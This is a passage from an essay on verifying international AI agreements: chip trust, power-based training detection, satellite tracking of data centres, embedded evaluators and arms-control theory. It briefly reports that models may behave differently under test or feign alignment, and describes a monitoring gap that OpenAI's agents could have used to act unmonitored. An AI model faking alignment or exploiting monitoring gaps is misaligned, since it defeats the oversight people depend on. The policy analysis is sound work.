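American inspectors who relied on a record made by a Huawei chip would have to trust that Huawei had not built in a way to falsify it, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia in the same way. Each government would also worry that the other's monitoring devices were meant to spy on or sabotage its data centres.

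*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), concludes that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of devices, and 300 would probably be enough to reveal a fault present in 1% of them. Sampling protects a state from cheating better than from espionage, because a single bugged monitoring device beside the right server might do serious harm. If one device in 10,000 were bugged, taking apart 300 would find it only 3% of the time.

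Simple monitoring devices make the problem easier to manage. Both sides could use the same published design, oversee manufacturing together and limit how much data the devices send out. Harack and colleagues point out that the devices don't need the most advanced chips, so the parties could make them in older factories that are easier to supervise.

Harack and colleagues describe two complete systems. In one, the AI chips use their existing confidential computing features to produce commitments, which are hashes that later prove what data and code the chips used. In the other, inspected equipment in the data centre's network produces commitments for all the traffic. Both systems depend on a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The operator would later reveal the real data there to a program that checks it against the rules. The researchers still list a realistic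 plan for such a centre as future work.

Running both systems would give each government two sources of evidence that don't depend on trusting the same hardware. It would also be expensive, and engineers don't yet know how hard or costly the network version would be at full scale.

### Telling training from inference

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports two earlier experiments on individual chips, both with encouraging results. Gargiulo and Kulp used the current a chip drew to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on model families that were new to their software. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip, using readings from the chips themselves. An inspector would have to trust that those readings had not been falsified.

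Both teams also tested whether the software could detect training that operators had disguised. Detection stayed high against most disguises but fell below 50% in the worst cases, when the software had not seen anything similar. Gargiulo and Kulp recovered at least 98% with a second test.

Kimpson tried to avoid this weakness by building a detector that learned only from permitted work, here inference and idling, and flagged anything else. A sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

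It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at one every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of them if false alarms are scattered, because a large training run would affect thousands of chips at the same time, but nobody has tested whether they are scattered.

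The detector is only as reliable as the recording of permitted work it learned from. When Kimpson left part of that work out, the detector's alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would have noticed. When the recording was corrupted, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and did not include an operator who adapted to the detector.

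Putting one meter on a whole data centre would be far cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops methods for identifying training from such power readings. Real recordings were not available, so it tests the methods on simulated data, and they remain unproven in an actual data centre.

Even a detector that perfectly distinguished training from inference could not show whether a declared training run used forbidden data or exceeded a compute limit, though it could support a ban on training. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a large part of it is inference, since the model spends much of the time attempting tasks and having its attempts scored. Limits on traffic between servers, which are meant to allow inference and hinder training, might therefore slow reinforcement learning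 very little.

### How soon it could work

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre calculations today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They make pessimistic assumptions, including fast progress in algorithms and training spread efficiently over many small sites. But they expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after those five years.

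They estimate that monitors outside the chip might take as little as several months of concentrated work to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers have to redesign the chips and then sell enough of them to matter. Selling enough may not take long, because the world's stock of chips is growing so fast.

These are expert judgements about systems that nobody has assembled. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers have solved a list of open problems and hostile testers have tried to break the results. As of early 2025, most of those problems were receiving little or no attention. They mention funding of $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025. The total would buy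 at most about 560 H100s at $25,000 each.

Some groups want governments to take over this work. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. It also reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to develop the ability to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

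States that did not want to wait could send inspectors instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, from August 2026, proposes a much more intrusive "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies. They would question employees and read internal messages, work logs and code, with AI agents to help them search. The article argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide.

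Whole-lab inspection needs no new chips, and it would let inspectors ask why a lab ran a calculation as well as what the calculation was. It has not been tried between rival states. Inspectors could miss a secret project elsewhere, and they would see far more of each company's secrets than Shavit's hashes would reveal.

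## What can be observed besides chips

An AI project uses electricity, gives off heat, employs people who might reveal it, and produces a model that somebody can test. The critics' second premise, that compute is the only input to AI that outsiders can measure, is therefore not literally true. The other evidence helps a treaty if inspectors can count it, as they can count missiles, or if it reliably indicates a dangerous system, but very little of it meets both conditions.

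### Electricity, cooling and buildings

At 40% utilisation, finishing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 H100s.

Each H100 uses about 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and network, so the site would need roughly 40 MW. A year-long run needs only 8,000 H100s and about 11 MW.

Either run would fit easily inside the largest AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic had about 1,037 MW of capacity for computing equipment in November, and xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 MW. The 40 MW run would use about 4% of New Carlisle's capacity, so the site's total power use would not reveal it. Satellite images and power records are more useful for finding undeclared sites.

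Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how outsiders can identify data centres by their combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then estimate a site's power from the size and number of its cooling units. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, Epoch AI's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

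Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true power. At New Carlisle, an error of that size could exceed 400 MW, the power used by ten of the 40 MW runs. Epoch's analysts once estimated an unrealistic 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

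Outsiders can measure sites in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's evidence that one building was operating included coloured streaks in a satellite image, which show that the cooling fans were turning. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the estimate was 184 MW and 89,000 H100-equivalents until November 2026. The correction of 8,000 H100-equivalents is as large as the year-long run above.

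Finding sites is harder than measuring them. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database concentrates on large, recent, mostly American sites, and owners had announced many of them, so the figure is weak evidence of how many secret sites analysts would find.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction but poor for finding unknown data centres or watching them operate. Satellite and aerial images have been useful at two sites whose locations outsiders already knew. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.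 In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, where the company had been seeking permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out what data centres of different sizes would look like from above.

| Size | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else such equipment is common |
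|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

By one estimate, satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW. That estimate rests on one piece of software, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, the year-long run at 11 MW is barely above the limit, and an owner could keep each site below it by splitting the run between two buildings. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the same ability would take only about 0.4 MW after three years.

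Electricity companies could help inspectors find data centres, which draw a large, steady load. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The chemical weapons inspectorate visits about 240 industrial sites a year. At that rate, inspectors could visit 1,325 data centres in five and a half years. The 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW would take them 42 to 125 years.

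All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for hidden sites with sensors that detect underground digging and with infrared images, since a data centre stays at a nearly constant temperature. It also warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. For declared sites, Baker and colleagues propose adopting the IAEA's checks of building designs to look for hidden rooms.

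Some researchers have worried that data centres could be hidden on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that power and cooling for 100,000 H100s would be manageable there, but repairs would not. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 would have one every half hour, in sealed capsules that nobody can open under water. Satellites would probably not detect the heat, but they could track the ships that lay the power cable, and there may be only 20 to 30 such ships in the world. Teague and colleagues think underground or disguised sites on land are a more likely way to cheat.

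Physical signs such as electricity use and cooling are fairly easy to measure, at least at large sites. Like chip counts, they indicate how much compute a site has, so they can expose a false declaration of chips but not a dangerous capability.

### Staff, money and secrets

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including buildings. The 40 MW site would cost about $1.5 billion and the 11 MW site about $430 million. A listed company would struggle to hide $1.5 billion from its auditors, but a large state could put it in a military budget. Only two of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared use financial intelligence.

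People with the right experience are scarcer than money. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence would let inspectors interview researchers and monitor the jobs and whereabouts of those who had worked on restricted topics. Its notes cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very expensive training run. An intelligence service could follow 150 people. But the figure is one executive's guess at how many people he would trust, and monitoring them would miss any specialists a state trained in secret.

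A single insider can reveal more than a satellite. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, gave photographs of its secret weapons work to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Article X of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* would forbid dismissal, prosecution and other reprisals against people who report hidden data centres or banned training, and would also protect their families. But a government breaking the treaty would be responsible for enforcing that rule, so whistleblowers would probably need refuge abroad.

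Staff may keep quiet even under much milder threats. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

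National intelligence can reach places that inspectors cannot, but it is hard to use as evidence. A government that intercepts a message about a secret training run may not want to reveal how it did so, and if it withholds the source, the accused can deny the claim. No treaty could set a limit on intelligence reports or informants, but they can provide evidence of intent that is missing from chip counts and power bills, such as an order to keep a cluster off the register.

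### Testing the model

Capability tests come closest to what Bengio's rule requires. If testers get a model to break into a protected computer network, they have shown directly that it can, whatever its training compute. Their failure to do so is much weaker evidence. Suppose the model succeeds in 5% of its attempts. Testers who tried ten times would have a

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

chance of seeing no success at all. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic says that evaluators must be able to recognise when a test has failed, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned with its developer's intentions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

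Testers also have to know which model they are testing. A hash of the weights, taken before the test and checked again in the data centre, would show that the developer had not swapped the model for a weaker one, but it would not reveal a second, more dangerous model elsewhere.

Incident reports are easy to count, but a higher count could mean either more dangerous systems or more careful developers. Developers also can't report incidents they don't notice. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a weakness in OpenAI's internal monitoring that the company's AI agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. Two outside organisations found the weakness: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

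### Evaluators inside the companies

METR and Redwood found the weakness because OpenAI had given them inside access. In September 2026, companies began to promise such access publicly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that companies embed outside evaluators, with access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that OpenAI said a few days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

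On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out what it asks of each company:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use, and stop them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
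- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The AI Responsibility Accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or standard testing method. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The companies then had to settle what evaluators could publish. Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic called this an inaccurate description of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

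Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. In mid-October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic cannot block what METR publishes. It can require cuts in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the state and do not depend on the bank's invitation.

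Treaty inspectors would need details of a mixture-of-experts model's architecture to estimate its training compute. Anthropic does not share such details about its models with METR.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, announced in September, was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for that work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against significant commercial ties of this kind.

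METR and Redwood conducted their review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, before the pledges. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings just because it dislikes them. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of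 evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised, because OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs.

These arrangements show that outsiders can work inside a leading AI company and find faults it had missed. They still fall far short of arms control, because American companies chose the evaluators and can end the arrangements, and Beijing has no reason to trust those evaluators.

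### Why nobody can keep an inventory of models

Copying a model leaves the original in place, as the critics point out, and takes very little time or equipment. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer them in

(810 × 8) ÷ 10 = 648 seconds, or about 11 minutes.

If a treaty allowed a country three copies of a model and inspectors found exactly three, they still could not tell whether there was a fourth. A state that secretly moves a missile leaves a gap at the base where the database lists it, but secretly copying a model leaves no such gap. A developer could also delete a model in front of inspectors, as the superpowers destroyed their missiles, but the inspectors could not tell whether it was the last copy.

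Limiting how fast data can leave a building slows theft. At one megabit per second, the same file would take 75 days to copy out. The limit does less to protect a treaty than to protect a company from thieves, because the company's own government could order someone to carry out a drive.

A copy needs chips to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of them could hold this model at two bytes per parameter. Two ordinary servers would be enough, and satellites would not detect them. A state that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need far more chips, which a chip register might reveal.

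### Monitoring research

Research ideas are harder to observe than weights, which are stored in files and take a lot of computing to make. An idea may exist only in someone's head. Since better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous system needs, some treaty drafters want to limit research as well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research.

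Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates how broad such a rule would be. The research it restricts includes any improvement to the capability or efficiency of frontier models, methods of training on scattered or consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which of these activities to ban and which to allow under supervision, and could change the boundary as the field developed.

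That boundary would be very hard to police. An engineer who finds a way to make a medical model cheaper to run may also have found a way to make every other model cheaper to train. Researchers sometimes make such discoveries by accident, and Article IX would have each country set up a secure channel for reporting them. Inspectors cannot detect an idea by physical measurement or confiscate it once two people have discussed it.

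Article IX therefore relies on watching people. Besides interviewing and tracking researchers, it would place permanent auditors in selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI labs and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A former lab might employ hundreds of people on permitted work, and an auditor would have to understand all of it well enough to notice any forbidden research. The draft does not specify which of these methods inspectors would use.

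The nuclear precedent for controlling knowledge is not encouraging. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thought of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after similar information had appeared elsewhere. Secrecy mattered less than it might have, because a reader of the article still needed plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb. Someone who learns a better AI training method needs only chips to use it, and the better method reduces the number required.

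The need for chips also helps inspectors a little here. Some improvements show their full value only in large training runs, so a researcher might have to confirm one on a cluster that inspectors were watching. The inspectors would probably learn of the idea then, but it would already exist.

### Declared and hidden laboratories

At a declared laboratory, this evidence can make up for much of the weakness of a compute count. If a compute threshold missed a small but unexpectedly capable model, evaluators with access to the staff and test results could still ask to examine it. They would depend on the laboratory to show them the right model and on the government to let them stay.

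Evaluators cannot test a model in a laboratory they don't know exists. To find a secret laboratory, inspectors would have to track buildings, power use and money, and rely on informants and intelligence. A secret project larger than 10 MW would risk exposure through all of these, which is a real deterrent. But a project that started from copied weights, or began a few years later with better algorithms, might need only a few hundred chips. Finding it would depend on the chip register or on someone who worked there reporting it.

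## Secrecy, breakout time and the willingness to accept inspection

Chip registers, sensors in data centres and evaluators in laboratories all depend on governments letting outsiders in. Governments have seldom agreed to this, even during expensive arms races. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help their own government win a war. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access.

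### How much inspection a deal needs

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that might secretly build a forbidden weapon and another that monitors the first. In each period, the first state can attempt to build the weapon, at some cost and with some chance of success. If it succeeds, the other state finds out at once, but the balance of power has already shifted. If it fails, the other state may still detect the attempt. Either success or detection ends the deal, and the two states return to an arms race or go to war.

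Leaving aside the discount that states apply to future gains, cheating does not pay as long as

chance that the deal ends × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × value of the weapon − cost of the attempt.

Suppose an attempt costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of success each month. The weapon is worth 60 units to the cheat and the deal 10, both compared with having no deal. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5, so the cheat must face at least a 50% chance of losing the deal. Successful attempts account for 10%, and inspectors must supply the rest:

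0.1 + 0.9 × detection rate = 0.5, which gives a detection rate of about 44%.

If better technology raised the chance of success to 15%, inspectors would have to detect about 76% of failed attempts.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, beyond which the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If inspections in the example were safe only up to a detection rate of 60%, the two states could make a deal when the minimum was 44% but not when it was 76%. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

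The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. This assumes that enough access would make detection certain. Inspectors could come close to certainty at a uranium plant, but not with an algorithm that exists only in a researcher's head, so some limits on AI would fail even if nobody had military secrets to protect.

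### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods, including the years between the world wars. In those years, the naval powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily spot a battleship under construction. They failed to agree on aircraft and armies. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so inspectors would have had to look closely, and Britain feared they would expose its weaknesses. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and that Britain's safety depended on other countries not knowing this. Data centres resemble those aircraft factories more than shipyards, since their owners can switch them from civilian to military work without rebuilding them.

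In Iraq the trade-off prevented a deal. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though he planned to restart them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the offices of the security service that guarded him. That service was also responsible for hiding weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But Saddam also had reason to keep them out, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as proof that he had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Inspection schemes such as Shavit's, which would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, could make the same mistake.

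The INF Treaty was a Cold War success. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The second round of talks instead limited permanent monitoring to the factories at Votkinsk and in Utah, and produced a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had by then concluded that their generals objected to inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

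The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is important, but a handful of case studies is not a statistical test. The INF case also fits a simpler account, in which Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty and therefore found the risks of inspection tolerable.

### An agreement to declare large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this reasoning to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covered. Larger runs would be legal only if the country declared them and allowed monitoring. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical office would compare these records with chip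 inventories and ask for access if they did not match. The two countries would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

Such an agreement would reduce the risk of being surprised without capping what either side could build. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers this a more modest bargain than a limit on capability. He takes three warnings from arms control.

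Evidence of compliance tends to reveal secrets too. To confirm that a training run stayed below a treaty's compute threshold, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are calculating. From this, they could work out how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises training.

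Better monitoring can also enable better spying. Even if each statement says only that a run complied, the timing of hundreds of them shows when and how often a laboratory runs experiments. An analyst with AI tools could combine these statements with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and publications. A cautious government would also worry about what its rival might extract from the stored data using the AI systems available in ten years.

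Daley also warns that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. Someone has to decide how large a hidden training run the monitors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. In the 1963 test ban talks, for example, opponents could point out that a test might be muffled in an underground cavity. This was possible, but how much it mattered depended on assumptions about geology and secrecy that each camp chose to suit itself.

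Daley's central claim is that these problems make one another worse. Better inspection technology could therefore make agreement harder. If engineers doubled the amount of information that inspectors can extract from a data centre's network traffic, for example, the host government would fear espionage more and release less traffic. The inspectors' government would then have more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the treaty would use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks would require more access, which would increase the host's fear of espionage again.

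This mechanism is plausible, but Daley offers no case in which the whole cycle occurred, and the INF sensor is a counterexample. It revealed only what was needed to check compliance with the treaty, and the two sides moved closer together. The danger comes mainly from instruments that reveal more than that. Daley's main remedy is to build systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and passed on. The neutral data centres that other researchers have proposed would serve this purpose. But the work Daley cites on minimal disclosure measured and reduced leaks in only six limited tasks, and protecting a national AI industry against a foreign intelligence service would be much harder.

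### Breakout time and detection time

Breakout time is how long a party needs to obtain what a limit forbids after deciding to break it. Detection time is how long the other parties need to find out. Breakout time minus detection time is the others' warning time, in which they have to agree on what the evidence means, decide how to respond and act.

For a limit on training runs, breakout time depends mostly on how many chips the cheat can use. The table assumes H100s at 40% utilisation.

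| H100s used | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Warning time for the 10²⁷ run if detection takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 year | 10 years | Almost 10 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 259 days |
| 300,000 | 10 days | 96 days | 66 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 29 days | None |

Monthly checks, the IAEA's goal for fresh high enriched uranium, would therefore give no warning of a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 chips. The speed of the fastest runs matters less if inspectors already monitor the clusters. Hiding 300,000 H100s would be difficult, and sensors on a declared site might detect forbidden training within minutes. A hidden cluster of 8,000 chips would be much harder to detect, but inspectors would have a year to find it because the run would take that long.

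The worst case for a declared site is an open breach. A government could expel the inspectors from a cluster of 300,000 H100s and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP ten days later. Other governments would know at once that something was wrong, as they did when Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, but they would have only ten days for diplomacy.

A developer could shorten the breakout time further by stopping a lawful run just below the limit. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP and the lawful run had reached 9 × 10²⁵, the same cluster could cross the limit within a day. But a model that had only just crossed it would be hardly more capable than the lawful one, and doubling the total compute would take more than a week. Developers also need time after training to test a model and put it to use. Nobody knows how long a new model would take to change the balance of power between states, so negotiators cannot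 say how much warning they need. By contrast, the IAEA could base its goals on how long it takes metalworkers to shape plutonium.

The value of a warning also depends on how the injured party can respond. Daley suggests closer inspection and the suspension of access to each other's markets. The injured party could also begin a matching run, but this works well only if it has a similar number of chips. If both sides had a million H100s and detection took ten days, the second to start would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP ten days after the first. China's share of the compute sold since 2022 is roughly a seventh of America's, and with a seventh as many chips the run would take about 200 days. Slow detection would therefore hurt China more, so China would have reason to insist on faster and more intrusive monitoring of American sites than the United States would like.

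Once a cheating party has trained a model and copied its weights, the other parties can no longer prevent the violation. Daley writes that a regime that detects the training run only then "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants chips to report during training, and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious runs.

### Leads, companies and enforcement

By the 1970s, each superpower could destroy the other no matter how many missiles its rival added, and Daley notes that some of their treaties rested partly on accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. In AI, one side may hope to win outright. *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the talks with China, as saying that America's best protection is for its laboratories "to maintain their substantial lead". A government that believes this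 has little reason to tell its rival about its largest training runs. Daley concedes that his agreement would suit a country that was behind, and that a leader expecting a decisive and lasting advantage would have no incentive to join.

Coe and Vaynman partly answer this by arguing that even a government that believes in superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost. An agreement might in principle preserve America's lead while slowing both sides. But China would then have to accept second place in writing, and it might refuse, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946. Daley's bargain is more likely if neither government is sure that a lead would last.

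The answer also assumes that arming is purely an expense. Unlike missiles, large training runs produce systems that companies sell, so both countries would lose income by restraining them. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge a similar gap in their theory. The powers of the 1920s could have made cheating easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the loss to their economies might have been too great. The National Institute for Public Policy goes furthest, calling it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It describes the rivalry as a contest over industrial inputs such as chip factories, energy and talent. This argument is stronger against a broad cap on AI than against an agreement to give notice of the largest training runs, which would let the contest continue.

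Companies own most of the large AI data centres, which should make inspection easier, because Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safest at civilian sites that play no part in a country's security. But the same clusters may also serve armed forces and intelligence agencies, and inspections could expose the companies' commercial secrets to foreign competitors. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, add that leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. A government that signed Daley's agreement would be promising that companies with their own interests would keep honest records.

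Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) claims that the United States usually hesitates to confront violators because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps to agreements long after opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly supports this claim, since the United States stayed in it for about five years after publicly accusing Russia of a violation. That delay was tolerable in a dispute over one type of missile, but an AI developer accused of a violation could finish the disputed training run and several successors in the same time. This is a strong reason to agree on consequences in advance.

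### Working together before a treaty

Panda criticizes the nuclear analogy but thinks it is useful for verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter post, Panda and James McKeon (2026) argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both domestic and international, and that AI will probably be no different. They still recommend doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They want governments to stop planning around the worst case, settle definitions and procedures carefully, and assemble technical advisers. They also propose an exchange between verification experts.

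The post's illustration shows the American and Soviet flags flying together at the Nevada Test Site in 1988, during the first of two Joint Verification Experiments. The experiments arose from a dispute over a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it, and the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. In August 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to measure an American explosion, and in September Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Americans buried a cable near the bomb and estimated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable along its length. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

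The experiments let each side see how the other's instruments worked and what they revealed. Daley thinks AI negotiators lack this information. In a small AI version, each country could hide a forbidden training run among permitted work on a test cluster and invite the other to find it, while both recorded what else the visitors learned. But the scientists of 1988 had a signed treaty and a single agreed quantity to measure. AI negotiators have neither, and they could not learn from a successful test what to limit.

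Daley prefers another precedent, the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas that later became part of the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. The group's work shows that shared technical work can come before political agreement, although it took two decades. He recommends shorter cycles of testing, which could start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. These tests would be a cheap precaution, and their results would make it harder for opponents of a treaty to invent a new technical objection each time agreement came close.

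### The talks between Washington and Beijing

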